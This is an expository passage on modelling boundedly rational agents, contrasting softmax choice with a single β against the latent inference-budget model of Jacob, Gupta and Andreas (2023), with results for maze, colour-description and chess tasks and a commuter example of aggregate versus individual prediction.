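Other mistakes arise because a good option is hard to find. An agent in a maze may go to the better of two exits when the route there is easy to see, but settle for the worse one when that route is complicated. The softmax probability depends on each exit's value, not on how hard the route is to work out, so no single β explains both choices.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) assume that people run a search procedure and stop early. The observer estimates the number of steps, called the inference budget, from their behaviour. This estimate takes little computation, because a 20-step search also produces the results of every shorter search. In the maze version of the model, the agent still chooses by softmax, but over the values its limited search has found.

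The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the next move in the maze and in chess, and the colour a speaker was describing in a communication game. In the maze and the colour game, the rival model infers a β. In chess, it infers how much players rely on habit instead of search.

| Task | Rival model | Inference budget |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, simulated agents | 20% | 44% |
| Describing colours, budget varies with skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
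| Describing colours, budget varies with difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, budget varies with the player's rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |

Jacob and colleagues used their own model to generate the agents' behaviour in the maze, so the large gain there isn't evidence about people. The result does show how badly softmax can fit when mistakes actually come from limited search. The estimated β was about the same for agents that looked one step ahead as for agents that looked twenty.

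With human data, the gains are tiny or negative. In the colour game, speakers describe one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out, and the budget is how many times they reason about how the other person will interpret their words. A model with no such reasoning scored 83.3%, so the task leaves little room for improvement. The estimated budgets are still informative. In chess, they rise with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as expected if they measure how much players think.

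### What a single β can represent

A single β works best when people make independent mistakes in choosing among clearly different options, and when the tasks are similar in difficulty and range of values. If the stakes, the difficulty or the person changes, the model can still fit if β changes too, but the observer then needs some other way to learn β. Adjusting β does not account for the effects of a decoy option, a favourable place on a list or a bad habit. As long as β is positive, softmax makes the best option the most likely one at every decision, so it can't describe someone who regularly chooses a worse one.

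People who always make the same choice can still produce softmax frequencies as a group. Suppose 73% of commuters always take the better of two routes and 27% always take the other, which has a value 1 lower. Softmax with β = 1 correctly predicts the share of traffic on each route, which is all a road planner needs. But a navigation assistant that applies the same model to one commuter will give the wrong probabilities every morning, because it assigns her a 27% chance of taking the worse route when she either always or never takes it.
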